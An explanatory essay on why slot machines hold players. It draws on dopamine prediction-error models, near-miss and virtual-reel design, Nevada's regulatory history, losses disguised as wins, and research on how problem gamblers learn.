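Redish's model of drug addiction, which he published in 2004, shows what it takes for an error never to vanish. A drug such as cocaine adds a dopamine surge D of its own, however well the user predicts the drug. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the usual error r − V becomes

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

V keeps rising with each dose because the error can never fall below D, however high V gets. With D at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each dose raises V by at least 0.1, so a hundred doses raise it by at least 10. Eventually the user values the drug above everything else. If the error were simply r − V + D, V would settle at r + D and learning would stop, just as it does for a somewhat larger reward.

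Clark cites some direct support from rats that give themselves cocaine. Their dopamine responds to both the cue and the drug, whereas a well-predicted natural reward should produce a response only to the cue. He describes the results in people as less clear.

Gambling has no such floor, because lost bets produce negative errors. If losses on the imaginary slot machine moved V only a sixth as much as wins, as the firing rates alone might suggest, V would settle at 3.6 instead of 0.9. If the player learned nothing from losses, V would settle at 9, the size of a win. Uneven learning can therefore make a losing game seem much better than it is, but it can't make V grow without limit.

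The monkeys gave little sign of such a bias. The burst at the picture rose roughly in line with the probability of reward. If the monkeys had learned from shrunken negative errors, they would have valued the 25% picture about two-thirds as much as the certain one. Niv and colleagues suggest that another chemical messenger, perhaps serotonin, carries the negative errors. People with gambling problems may still learn unevenly from wins and losses, and Heck and colleagues describe a later model from Redish's group that offers a possible reason. In the model, large or volatile errors, including those caused by an uncertain environment, make a learner give too much weight to striking cues and too little to negative feedback. Lasting errors would then cause the bias that the simpler argument lacks. This result comes from a model and still needs testing in gamblers.

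Brain scans suggest that slot-machine players do learn as the theory predicts, at least in part. Clark describes a study in which only one of two groups practised on a slot machine before the scan. The practised group responded less to jackpots in the striatum and amygdala and more to the spinning reels, as though the response had moved from the reward to the cue. But when wins are unpredictable, most of the prediction error should still occur at the win. On the imaginary machine, complete learning reduces the error at a win only from 9 to 8.1, so a large drop in the response to jackpots would have to come partly from something else, such as the novelty wearing off.

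### Cues that attract more when they predict less

A cue can strongly attract someone even if they don't misjudge its value. Robinson and Berridge proposed in 1993 that repeated, intermittent drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people overreact to drugs and their cues. This effect, which they call incentive sensitisation, increases "wanting" but not liking, and can last for years after the person stops taking the drug. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and steady. Robinson and Berridge now think that some people may also become sensitised to gambling, food or sex without taking any drug.

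Most of the evidence that uncertainty contributes to this comes from a procedure in which a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish whatever the rat does. Some rats, called goal-trackers, wait at the dish. Others, called sign-trackers, go to the lever and sniff or gnaw it. Both learn equally well that the lever predicts food, but only the sign-trackers show a strong surge of dopamine when the lever appears. Heck and colleagues see this as a problem for the view that dopamine signals only prediction errors, since both types of rat have learned the same prediction.

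The stronger attraction of a lever that brings food only half the time is associated with greater dopamine release in sign-trackers. Rats that started training under high uncertainty kept responding more vigorously after the odds improved. Pigeons trained on uncertain rewards kept pecking more even after experimenters replaced the cue. These lasting changes resemble the heightened response to amphetamine in rats previously exposed to variable-ratio schedules.

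The effect is harder to explain than to demonstrate. Heck and colleagues point out that if a cue gets its attraction from the reward, a lever that delivers half as much food should be less attractive. They suggest that an unreliable cue may instead act as a challenge, triggering stress hormones that mobilise effort and also raise dopamine. This would also explain why animals work harder for uncertain rewards but almost never choose them over certain ones. The explanation fits gambling less well, because people choose to gamble.

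The most relevant evidence from people is a brain-imaging study of 12 men with gambling disorder. After a dose of amphetamine, they released more dopamine in the dorsal striatum than healthy men did, and the release was greater in those with more severe symptoms. Clark notes that people addicted to stimulants release less dopamine than healthy people. People with drug addictions also tend to have fewer available dopamine D2 receptors in the striatum, but four imaging studies found no such difference between people with gambling disorder and controls.

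Sensitisation predicts high release. But the researchers tested these men once, after the disorder had developed, so they can't tell whether gambling raised the men's dopamine response or whether men who respond strongly are more likely to develop a problem. Only the rat experiments can separate these two explanations, because the experimenter decides which rats get uncertain rewards.

In brain scans of blood flow, which measure dopamine only indirectly, the reward system of problem gamblers was overactive in some studies and underactive in others. The type of reward may partly explain the difference. In one study, 18 men with gambling disorder worked harder than controls for money but less hard for erotic pictures, and their ventral striatum responded weakly to the erotic cues.

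### Dopamine and the taste for risk

Dopamine might also push people toward risky options at the moment of choice, without their learning anything false about the odds. Moeller, Grohn and colleagues, in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking* (2021), start from a standard account of the basal ganglia, in which one pathway promotes an action and tracks its better outcomes, while another opposes it and tracks its worse ones. Dopamine strengthens the first pathway relative to the second. The pull A of an option is then

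A = Q + tanh(ωδ) × S

where Q is the option's average reward, S is the typical distance of its rewards from that average, δ is the prediction error just before the choice and ω sets the strength of the effect. The function tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. Good news before a choice makes spread attractive, and bad news makes it repellent.

To test this, the researchers had 27 volunteers repeatedly choose between pairs of abstract images that gave points. Two images gave 60 points on average and two gave 40. At each average, one image was variable, with a spread of about 16, and the other was steady, with a spread of about 4. Seeing the two good images together is about 10 points better than expected, and seeing the two poor ones is about 10 points worse. If this makes the multiplier 0.5 for the good pair and −0.5 for the poor pair, the variable image has the stronger pull in the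 good pair (68 against 62) and the weaker pull in the poor pair (32 against 38). As the volunteers learned the images, they gradually came to prefer the variable image in the good pair and the steady one in the poor pair.

Moeller and colleagues didn't measure dopamine. A rival model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises also fitted the choices slightly better overall, although it reproduced the shift in risk preference less well. The result is hard to apply to slot machines because the prediction errors that affected risk-taking came from seeing the options. A version of the model in which the error from the previous outcome drives risk-taking fitted worst, so the study gives no reason to think that a win makes the next bet riskier. Someone who stays at one machine already knows what the next spin offers and should feel no surprise before it. The effect might help explain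 why a player raises the stake when a bonus round appears, but not why they keep playing for hours.

The strongest evidence that dopamine can cause gambling comes from medicine. People with untreated Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, are less prone than others to addictive behaviour. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, and some of them begin to gamble compulsively. In an experiment Clark describes, these drugs made affected patients take more risks for gains without changing how they responded to possible losses. But other patients on the same drugs start to binge on food, shop compulsively or pursue sex, none of which involves much gambling. This suggests that the drugs increase "wanting" in general rather than a specific taste for risk. A slot machine also may not affect the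 dopamine system the way a drug does. In rats, stimulant drugs raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens at least fivefold, while food raises it by 37%. But when rats can choose between cocaine and sugar, about nine in ten take the sugar, so the size of the dopamine increase is a poor guide to what an animal will choose.

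## Near misses on slot machines

A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) contrasts near misses in gambling with those in basketball. A free throw that almost goes in is useful feedback, because the player can repeat whatever brought the ball closer. But practice doesn't improve a slot player's odds, and two cherries are no better a sign of a coming win than any other loss. Near misses suit experiments well because a researcher can change how often they occur without changing how often the machine pays.

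### How a machine shows more near misses than its reels suggest

A mechanical slot machine with three reels of 22 stops each has 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 equally likely results. At least one of them has to be the jackpot, so the jackpot can't be rarer than 1 in 10,648. In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes received a patent for a way around that limit. For each reel, a computer picks a random stop on a longer "virtual reel", and a table links that stop to a position on the physical reel. The physical reel turns to that position only to display the result.

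In *Slot Machines*, Harrigan (2007) gives an example with 64 virtual stops. The top symbol, a double seven, takes up two of the 22 positions on the physical reel (9.1%) but only two of the 64 virtual stops (3.1%). A player who judges the odds from the reel will think the symbol lands on the payline, the row that counts, about three times as often as it does. The patent mentions a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

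Virtual reels make wins rarer than they look, but they don't produce extra near misses on their own. To produce them, designers link many virtual stops to the blanks on either side of a top symbol, a technique called clustering. In another machine that Harrigan describes, the virtual reel has 72 stops, with one linked to a jackpot symbol, five to the blank above it and five to the blank below. The symbol therefore lands on the payline in one spin out of 72 and directly above or below it, where the player can still see it, in ten out of 72.

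If all three reels were laid out this way, the three jackpot symbols would line up once in 72³ = 373,248 spins, but all three would be visible somewhere in the window about once in 280 spins. For every jackpot, the player would see 1,330 spins in which all three symbols appeared but did not line up. If every stop were equally likely, the player would see 26 such spins per jackpot. Harrigan notes that a regulator could permit virtual reels but prevent clustering by allowing only one blank stop on each side of a paying symbol.

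Makers of three-reel machines also used an older method, putting more winning symbols on the first two reels than on the third. The reels stop one after another, so players often saw two matching symbols and then a miss.

### What Nevada allowed

The Nevada State Gaming Control Board approved virtual reels unanimously in 1983. The applicant, Elsinore, argued that they would allow larger jackpots, such as $2,500 on a nickel machine. Rival manufacturers objected. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that the display would mislead players, but added that Bally would build such machines too if there was demand. Ray Pike, a lawyer for the manufacturer IGT, was worried about jackpot symbols that appeared beside the payline more often than the odds justified. He called them false advertising, but said that IGT would certainly want to offer them if the board allowed it, because they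 would give it a competitive advantage.

Harrigan's study of seven later machines with virtual reels weakens the argument about jackpots. Four of the machines had a published top prize, and none of those four paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-coin bet. A machine with 10,648 possible results could easily offer that prize at a profit.

The dispute returned in 1988 over machines made by Universal, a Japanese company. Universal's program first determined whether a spin had won. If it had lost, the program picked a losing combination from a table, often one with jackpot symbols on the payline. The Los Angeles Times, in *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*, reported that the Nevada Gaming Commission voted 4 to 1 to make Universal alter its machines, nearly 10% of the state's 122,000. Everyone at the hearing agreed that almost all slot machines were misleading to some degree.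 Universal's lawyer saw no real difference between showing near misses on the payline and showing them beside it. Pike, again representing IGT, admitted to "subliminal inducements" above and below the payline but said that his company hadn't "toyed with the pay line".

The commission accepted that distinction in 1989. It ruled that programs creating a high number of near misses on the payline were unacceptable, but virtual reels creating them above and below the payline were acceptable (Harrigan, 2008, *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*).

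The ruling has some logic. Ed Allen, who ran the regulator's testing laboratory, said that a sophisticated player should be able to work out the odds by counting how often winning symbols land on the payline. This method still works with clustering. If the jackpot symbol lands on each payline position once in 72 spins, the player can multiply the three frequencies to get the correct odds. On Universal's machines, the same calculation would overstate the chance of winning. The ruling therefore protected players who keep such counts, but did very little for a player who glances at the window and sees three sevens slightly out of line.

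Nevada then banned any "variable secondary decision" that affected the displayed result. Draft rules in Ontario in 2007 let jackpot symbols appear next to the payline up to 12 times as often, on average, as on it, whereas the standards in Australia and New Zealand prohibited displays that improperly indicated a near miss. The Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) now requires machines to display the outcome in an "accurate and non-misleading manner", and its minimum standards mention neither near misses nor virtual reels. The standards are stricter for machines that imitate live games, which spinning reels do not. A machine that simulates dice must give each number its normal probability or tell the player that it does not.

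### One spin, error by error

Temporal-difference learning predicts how a near miss should affect a player who knows the odds. A simple machine might have three reels that stop from left to right, each showing the winning symbol with probability ½, and pay 8 for three winning symbols. Ignoring the price of playing, a spin is worth 8 × ⅛ = 1 before any reel stops, 2 after one winning symbol, 4 after two, and either 8 or 0 once the third reel stops. Each change in value is a prediction error.

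| Result | Value at each step | Errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss on the first reel | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Miss on the second reel | 1, 2, 0 | +1, −2 | −1 |
| Near miss | 1, 2, 4, 0 | +1, +2, −4 | −1 |
| Win | 1, 2, 4, 8 | +1, +2, +4 | +7 |

The errors in every losing spin add up to −1. Each value along the way is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values affect the total. (The same cancellation applies to learning progress.) If a player counts good and bad surprises equally, a near miss should be as discouraging as any other loss.

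One way to break the tie is to give bad surprises less weight than good ones. If good surprises have a weight of 1 and bad ones a weight of d, a near miss adds up to 3 − 4d and a miss on the first reel to −d, so the near miss scores higher whenever d is below 1. At d = ½, the near miss scores +1 and the early miss −½. Dopamine neurons show a similar imbalance, because their firing rises further than it falls, but Fiorillo's monkeys gave little sign of giving bad surprises less weight when they learned. People who feel losses more strongly than gains have a d above 1, and near misses should discourage them more than other losses do.

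When good and bad errors have unequal weights, how the machine reveals its result matters. Good and bad errors are equally large on average, so the weighted errors in a spin add up to an average of (1 − d) times the average good error. On this machine, each reel contributes 0.5 to the average good error, for a total of 1.5 per spin. If all three reels stopped at once, the total would be 0.875. Stopping them one by one therefore makes a spin considerably more enjoyable for a biased learner.

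Extra near misses would make things worse for the casino if players knew the odds. Suppose the first two reels each match 80% of the time and the third about 19.5% of the time, so the chance of winning is still one in eight. Near misses now make up about 52% of spins instead of 12.5%. But an experienced player has learned that two matches mean little, so the errors in a near miss shrink to +0.25, +0.31 and −1.56, and the average good error drops to about 1.2. Extra near misses therefore help the casino only as long as players overestimate what two matches are worth.

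A near miss could also motivate people because they take it as evidence of skill. In basketball they would be right, since a player who has just come close is more likely to score soon. A learner built for such tasks would value near misses as signs of later success, and could keep doing so on a slot machine, where each spin is independent of the last.

A third possibility is that a near miss could make the next spin look better than an early miss would, even to an unbiased learner, although the effect averages out over many spins. In the simplest version of temporal-difference learning, each error corrects only the forecast just before it. With a learning rate of 0.1, a near miss raises the value of starting a spin from 1 to 1.1, because the first reel matched, and lowers the value of two matches from 4 to 3.6. That second correction affects the starting value only through later spins, whereas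 a miss on the first reel lowers the starting value to 0.9 immediately. In this version, a near miss would also make the next spin exactly as attractive as a win does, which is hard to believe of real gamblers.

### The urge to continue

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, tested these ideas on a simplified machine with two reels. The left reel was set to one of six icons, and the right reel then spun for a few seconds. If it stopped on the same icon, which happened on one spin in six, the volunteer won 50 pence. On two spins in six, the matching icon stopped one place above or below the payline, and on the other three it stopped further away. Volunteers chose the icon on half the spins, and on the rest the computer chose it and they only pressed a key to confirm.

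After each spin, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were with the result and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the icon themselves, near misses felt worse than clear misses but made them want to play more. When the computer had chosen it, near misses made them want to play less.

Clark and colleagues scanned another 15 volunteers during the task. The ventral striatum and the insula, a region involved in bodily feelings and craving, responded to wins. They also responded more to near misses than to clear misses, whoever had chosen the icon. A simple account based on prediction errors does not easily explain this result, because a near miss ends with a larger disappointment than a clear miss and should lower the signal in the striatum. But brain scans are slow, so the signal from the rise in hope just before the reel stopped may have blended with the signal from the disappointment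 that followed. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how two opposite errors so close together would add up in a scan.

The skill explanation fits these results best, although the volunteers did not rate, spin by spin, whether they thought they were improving. The reels moved in the same way whoever chose the icon, so hope and disappointment should have been the same, yet near misses were encouraging when the volunteer had chosen and discouraging otherwise. The rostral anterior cingulate, part of the frontal cortex, also responded more to near misses than to clear misses only when the volunteer had chosen. Volunteers did rate their chances of winning higher when they made the choice, which might have made their prediction errors larger, but it is hard to see how that would turn a discouraging event into an encouraging one.

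Most of the extra motivation came from spins in which the icon stopped one place past the payline. Near misses that stopped one place short had much less effect. If players were simply confusing near misses with wins because the two look alike, both kinds of near miss should have increased motivation equally.

Marciano, Bellier and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic expectations*, measured what players expect during those last moments. Thirty people watched a similar machine slow down and could switch as often as they liked between betting on it and taking a small sure amount. Their payment depended on which option they held at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch as soon as their expectations changed. Between one second and half a second before the reel stopped, they were betting on the machine 58% of the time if the icon was about to overshoot and 31% of the time if it was going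 to stop short. In the last half-second, betting fell on the spins that overshot and rose on those that stopped short.

An overshoot therefore raises the player's hopes further and disappoints them sooner. If good surprises count for more than bad ones, an overshoot should motivate the player more, as Clark and colleagues observed. This unequal weighting can explain why the two kinds of near miss differ, but it can't easily explain why the effect depended on who chose the icon.

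The betting results show that expectations rise and fall within a single spin, as they do in models of temporal-difference learning. The brain recordings in the same project support this less directly. In 36 other people, an electrical signal at the top of the head followed much the same course as the bets. Marciano and colleagues then reversed the machine so that a match lost money. The bets reversed, but the brain signal kept roughly the same shape. The signal apparently tracks how certain people are that a match is coming, whether or not they want one, so it can't be a measure of expected reward.

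### Faster play and larger bets

Participants in the study by Clark and colleagues rated how eager they were to continue, but they could not lose money or decide when to stop. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, also measured how people played in a series of online experiments. Near misses again made people more eager to continue than clear misses did. People also played faster after a near miss, and in a separate experiment they bet more on the next spin.

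In both of Palmer's experiments that measured pleasantness, people rated near misses as more positive than clear misses, whereas the earlier volunteers had found them less pleasant. Near misses still increased motivation in Palmer's work, so frustration doesn't seem to be necessary for the effect. Harrigan describes a frustration theory by the psychologist Abram Amsel, in which failing to get an expected reward invigorates whatever the animal does next, more strongly the closer it was to the goal. This theory would explain why near misses make people want to play when they are unpleasant. Palmer's result also makes near misses a weak example of wanting something without liking it.

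Faster play and larger bets can harm people even if they don't spend longer at the machine. If near misses made someone play 10% faster and bet 10% more throughout, they would lose 21% more per hour on average. The experiments don't show an effect of that size. They compare behavior right after a near miss with behavior right after a clear miss, and part of the difference could come from clear misses slowing people down.

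### How long people play

The claim that near misses keep people playing goes back to Skinner, who argued in 1953 that because three bars pay the jackpot, two bars eventually become rewarding in themselves, at no cost to the owner. Harrigan relies on two experiments often cited in support of this claim, but Pisklak and colleagues found serious problems with both.

In the first, Kassinove and Schare (2001) gave groups of people near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins and then removed all wins and near misses. After that, the 30% group played another 10 spins or so on average before quitting, compared with about 6 and 7 in the other two groups. But the number of spins varied so much within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. It is also odd to credit near misses with the extra play, since it happened after they had been removed.

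Côté and colleagues (2003) had people play 48 spins with 9 wins and 12 near misses. Then the wins stopped, and players who still saw near misses played for longer than those who didn't. However, in the first 48 spins, the researchers had placed a near miss right before every win, so a near miss was followed by a win 75% of the time. The players who continued were responding sensibly to a signal that real machines don't provide.

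Pisklak and colleagues ran their own experiments without these flaws. Eight pigeons pecked a disc for food, and after each peck three lights came on from left to right. Three red lights meant food, which came after one peck in five. Two red lights on the left were a near miss. Two on the right were a "far miss", which had just as much red but showed a loss from the first light. After weeks of training the food stopped, and either near misses or far misses replaced the wins. The birds pecked an average of 613 times with the extra near misses and 784 times with the extra far misses. In a second experiment, with eight birds and blue lights in place of the unlit ones, they averaged 678 pecks with near misses and 573 with far misses. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with so few birds the results are weak evidence either way.

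The experiment with people was larger. Students paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents one time in five, so they made money until the wins stopped without warning after 300 plays. Of the 296 who took part, 178 played long enough to reach that point. Those who then saw near misses instead of wins did not play significantly longer, in the statistical sense, than those who saw far misses. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if near misses made no difference as if they did, which is weak evidence for no effect. Pisklak and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

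A third experiment raises doubts about this type of test. Another eight pigeons learned that one coloured light always came before food and another never did. They pecked almost exclusively at the first, although pecking it achieved nothing, so it had become attractive. Yet when the food stopped, the birds gave up equally quickly whether they saw that light 80% or 20% of the time. If even a cue that reliably predicts food doesn't prolong responding under these conditions, the test may be unable to detect a near-miss effect. That weakens both the negative and the positive results. Real slot machines also never stop paying altogether, so measuring persistence after the last win is an odd way to study casino gambling.

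Letting the animal choose avoids the problem. Pisklak and colleagues describe two such studies, by Stagner and colleagues (2015) and Fortes and colleagues (2017), in which pigeons consistently preferred the options without near misses, the opposite of what Skinner's account predicts. This may be because near misses make two matching lights a less reliable signal that food is coming.

There is little evidence from people spending money in more realistic settings. Sundali and colleagues (2012) analysed the records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino and found no sign that near misses made the players continue for longer or place more bets. Stange and Dixon (2020) repeated an earlier scratch-card study, registering their plan in advance. According to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in an atlas of replications,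 near misses gave people a stronger urge to continue than ordinary losses did, but didn't make them buy more cards.

The effect of near misses on the urge to play is fairly well established, since it appears in three sets of experiments and on two kinds of game. The effects on speed and bet size are plausible but have been tested less. There is no good evidence here that near misses keep people gambling for longer, although a modest effect remains possible. People can want the next spin more without playing longer, because the urge may fade within a few spins or because they stop when their money or free time runs out.

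A much better test is technically easy. A manufacturer could put two versions of a machine on a casino floor that differ only in the table that links virtual stops to blanks. Both would have the same odds and payouts, but one would show extra near misses. The casino could then check its records to see whether people played that version for longer.

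## Multi-line slot machines and losses that look like wins

Most video slot machines offer multi-line betting, in which the player makes many small bets on the same spin. A spin can then pay less than the player bet in total, and the machine plays a fanfare anyway. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Each bet covers one payline, a path across the reels, and pays if enough symbols match along it. *Losses disguised as wins evoke the reward positivity event-related potential* (Myles, Carter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 25 lines. Three aces match on line 6 and pay 15 cents, which leaves the player 10 cents down. A typical machine shows the 15 cents under the word "WIN", makes the aces flash and plays a short tune. It doesn't highlight the 24 losing lines or show the net result. Machine gamblers can complete a game every three to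 four seconds, according to the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll in *Addiction by Design* (2012).

### How extra lines multiply the fanfares

Suppose a player bets 5 cents on each of 20 lines, a total of $1, and one line pays 30 cents. The machine plays its fanfare and the player has lost 70 cents. How often this happens depends on the game. On a simple imaginary machine, each line might pay 30 cents 2.5% of the time and $5 another 0.75% of the time. The average payout per line is then

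0.025 × 30 + 0.0075 × 500 = 4.5 cents

so the machine keeps 10% of the money however many lines the player chooses. If the lines pay independently, the chance that at least one of n lines pays is 1 − 0.9675ⁿ. (On real machines the lines share symbols, so their payouts tend to come together.)

| Lines played | Total bet | Spins that pay something | Spins that pay more than the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
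| 1 | 5 cents | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 25 cents | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| 10 | 50 cents | 28.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | $1 | 48.4% | 14.1% |

A player who moves from 5 lines to 20 hears three times as many fanfares but has slightly fewer real wins. At 20 lines, 71% of the spins that pay something pay back less than the bet. The fanfares also make dry spells seem rarer than they are. The chance of going ten spins without a real win is 22%, but the chance of going ten without a fanfare is only about 0.14%.

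Real machines follow the same pattern. Turner, Moin and colleagues (2025) reviewed computer simulations of gambling games and report that the number of lines played affects both disguised losses and volatility (how widely results vary). On the imaginary machine, the standard deviation is $8.67 for a $1 bet on a single line and $1.94 for $1 spread over 20 lines.

A player who learns from money should find a disguised loss mildly disappointing. The average payout on a $1 bet is 90 cents, so a payout of 30 cents produces a reward prediction error of −60 cents, compared with −90 cents for a spin that pays nothing. A player who counts each fanfare as one win gets a positive error from the same 30-cent payout, and comes to expect 0.48 wins per spin when the real figure is 0.14. Disguised losses change what the player counts as a reward, but the errors still average zero in both cases, so there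 is no surplus of good surprises that learning can never cancel.

Many people seem to count losses as wins when the machine celebrates them. Myles and colleagues cite a series of simulated-gambling studies in which new and experienced players overestimated how often they had won more than they bet. People asked to describe the game aloud tended to call these losses wins. The overestimate also appeared in people who only watched someone else play and had no money at stake.

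### Brain responses to a payout below the stake

Myles and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 32 people, nearly all students, who had gambled no more than twice in the past year. Each placed 360 bets of 90 credits on a simplified slot machine. Half the spins paid nothing, a fifth paid 30 or 50 credits, another fifth paid 130 or 150, and a tenth paid 450. On average, players lost 9 credits per bet, a margin based on real machines in Victoria, Australia. They started with 20,000 credits and exchanged whatever remained for cash, at 1,000 credits to the Australian dollar.

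The researchers measured the reward positivity, a rise in voltage at the front and centre of the scalp about a quarter of a second after good news. It averaged 3.8 microvolts after a clear loss, 7.3 after a payout of 30, 8.0 after a payout of 50, 8.3 after a small win and 9.7 after a large one. The payouts of 30 and 50, which were disguised losses, were 78% and 93% of the way from a clear loss to a small win in voltage, but only 21% and 36% of the way in money.

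According to one prominent account, the reward positivity reflects a positive reward prediction error. The average payout was 81 credits, so payouts of 30 and 50 credits gave prediction errors of −51 and −31. If that account is right, the players responded to these losses as if they were better than expected.

The signal may have other explanations. It levels off as payouts grow (a win of 450 raised it only a little more than a win of 130), so similar voltages don't prove that people valued two outcomes equally. Every payout also came with a matching symbol, which clear losses lacked. Marciano and colleagues had already recorded a brain signal that tracked the approach of a match even when matches lost money, and a similar response may have contributed to this signal. Myles and colleagues also acknowledge that people who had to make 360 bets may have been trying to limit their losses, although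 break-even results in similar tasks don't usually produce a reward positivity.

The players' choices suggest a smaller effect than the voltages do. Before each spin, players picked one of two games that secretly had identical odds. They switched games after 33% of clear losses, 24% of disguised losses, 18% of small wins and 19% of large ones. Some of the gap between the two kinds of loss makes sense, because losing 40 or 60 credits is better than losing 90.

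An earlier experiment by Peterburs and colleagues (2013) suggests the opposite. In their card game, the stake was either 50 credits or nothing, so a payout of 20 or 30 credits could be a net loss or a gain. The brain's response to these payouts resembled its response to losses when people had paid the stake and its response to gains when they hadn't, although the key statistical test was not significant. The card game looked and sounded little like a slot machine, so people may be able to subtract the stake when a machine's presentation doesn't make it easy to forget.

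The most realistic evidence comes from Norway, where Leino and colleagues (2016) analysed 8,636 player accounts from a state-owned gambling company. Players were more likely to end a session after a clear loss than after a disguised one. Disguised losses may therefore prolong gambling. But a clear loss also leaves players with less credit, so some may have stopped because they had run out.

### Hot machines and cold machines

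Disguised losses could also mislead players about how the machine works. The psychologist Jan Peters published a theory of this in 2025 in *A neurocomputational account of multi-line electronic gambling machines*, which the University of Cologne summarises in *How the design of online slot machines affects gambling problems*. The theory builds on latent-state inference, which means working out from recent events which hidden condition the world is in. This is useful when conditions change, but on a slot machine it can lead players to believe in "hot" and "cold" periods.

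A player might think that a machine pays something on 65% of spins when hot and 30% when cold, and consider the two states equally likely at first. After four fanfares in five spins, Bayes' rule gives a 92% chance that the machine is hot. But on the imaginary 20-line machine, about 17% of five-spin stretches have at least four fanfares, even though the odds never change. The player calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that the machine has two states. Most of the fanfares that lead to this mistake are disguised losses.

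Peters argues that uncertain rewards, near misses, losses disguised as wins, and lights and sounds all activate dopamine mechanisms that strengthen the learning of these false states. He bases this theory on existing studies and proposes testing it by varying one design feature at a time and by giving drugs that act on dopamine.

A player who thinks one slot machine pays better than the one next to it may be right. Harrigan and Dixon (2022) used freedom-of-information law to obtain design documents for slot machines in Ontario, and found that two machines that look identical can return very different shares of the money bet. The player would be wrong, though, to think that a machine's odds had improved over the past few hours.

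### How problem gamblers learn from losses

Everything so far could happen to anyone who plays, but some people may also be slower to learn that they are losing. In *Computational and Neural Evidence for Altered Fast and Slow Learning from Losses*, Iigaya, Larsen and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 problem gamblers and 20 recreational gamblers as they learned to earn more money in one part of a task and to lose less in the other.

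The researchers modelled learning as a mixture of a fast process and a slow one. If an option that used to lose nothing starts to lose 1 every time, a learner with a learning rate of 0.5 expects a loss of 0.97 after five trials, while one with a rate of 0.05 expects a loss of 0.23. Caltech's *How Different Learning Modes May Explain Problem Gambling* reports that problem gamblers relied more than the other group on slow learning when learning from losses, but that the two groups otherwise behaved similarly in many ways.

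Slow learning wouldn't obviously keep someone at a slot machine, because the odds there don't change and a long memory gives the best estimate of fixed odds. It does more harm if the player starts with a lucky run, because the inflated estimate takes longer to come down. Slow learning could also keep someone betting on a sports strategy that has stopped working.

In *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 17 problem gamblers with 34 healthy people and found a different pattern. When there was a reward to win, the gamblers learned more from outcomes that were better than expected and less from outcomes that were worse. This kind of bias would make a losing game seem profitable indefinitely. Suzuki and colleagues found no evidence of a difference when the task was to avoid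 losses, which is where Iigaya and colleagues had found one.

The two results may be compatible. A disappointment in the first part of Suzuki's task was a missed reward rather than a loss, and the comparison group was healthy people, not recreational gamblers. However, both results depend on models fitted to small groups. In Suzuki's study, the gamblers' choices were not significantly less accurate after correction for multiple comparisons.

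*Computational modelling of reinforcement learning and functional neuroimaging of probabilistic reversal* found evidence, weak by its own standards, that people with gambling disorder repeated their choices less than others, whatever the feedback. This is hard to reconcile with stubborn persistence. In *Decomposition of Reinforcement Learning Deficits in Disordered Gambling via Drift Diffusion Modeling*, Wiehler and Peters (2024) found that 23 regular gamblers, most of whom met the criteria for gambling disorder, chose less accurately than 23 controls. Wiehler and Peters traced this partly to how the gamblers used what they had learned when choosing.

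Brain imaging results also conflict. Iigaya and colleagues found a stronger signal of loss prediction errors in problem gamblers' insula, whereas *Brain Imaging in Gambling Disorder*, a review, describes mostly weaker responses to losses, including in the insula. Both could be right, because a prediction error and a response to losing are different quantities. Problem gamblers probably learn from bad outcomes differently on average, but the findings differ on how. These studies, like the amphetamine study of men with gambling disorder, also can't show whether the difference came before the gambling.

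### The machine zone

All of these explanations assume that players are trying to win, or at least care whether they do. Schüll did field research in Las Vegas over fifteen years, and many of the heavy players she interviewed said they weren't trying to win.

Mollie, a hotel reservationist, played video poker in binges of up to two days, spent whole paychecks and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She told Schüll that winning had been exciting at first. As she played more, she understood her chances better but became less able to stop. When she won, she put the money back into the machine. She wanted to stay in what she called the machine zone, "where nothing else matters".

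Sharon, who had trained as a doctor and worked as a card dealer, even denied that she was really gambling. She knew that she would either win or lose and that the machine would let her continue either way. She described it as "one of the few places I'm certain about anything", unlike her dealings with people. Randall, an electronics technician, said that players could even erase themselves at the machines. Robert Hunter, a psychologist who treated gamblers in Las Vegas, heard much the same from his patients, who talked about numbness and escape rather than excitement.

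The sociologist Erving Goffman, who worked as a blackjack dealer in Las Vegas, had earlier described gambling as a chance to show courage in the face of fate. Schüll argues that machine gambling does nearly the opposite by insulating players from a life that already feels too unpredictable. At a trade show in Las Vegas, Schüll heard manufacturers discuss customers' desire for "time-on-device" and how newer machines helped players get into the zone.

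Multi-line betting suits players who want to play for longer. Someone who brings $20 to the imaginary machine and bets $1 a spin on a single line has a 52% chance of losing everything in the first 20 spins, which take just over a minute. If they spread each $1 bet over 20 lines, the chance falls to about two in a million. The average loss is 10 cents a spin either way. A 30-cent payout on a $1 bet is still a loss, but for a player like Mollie it also covers nearly a third of the next spin.

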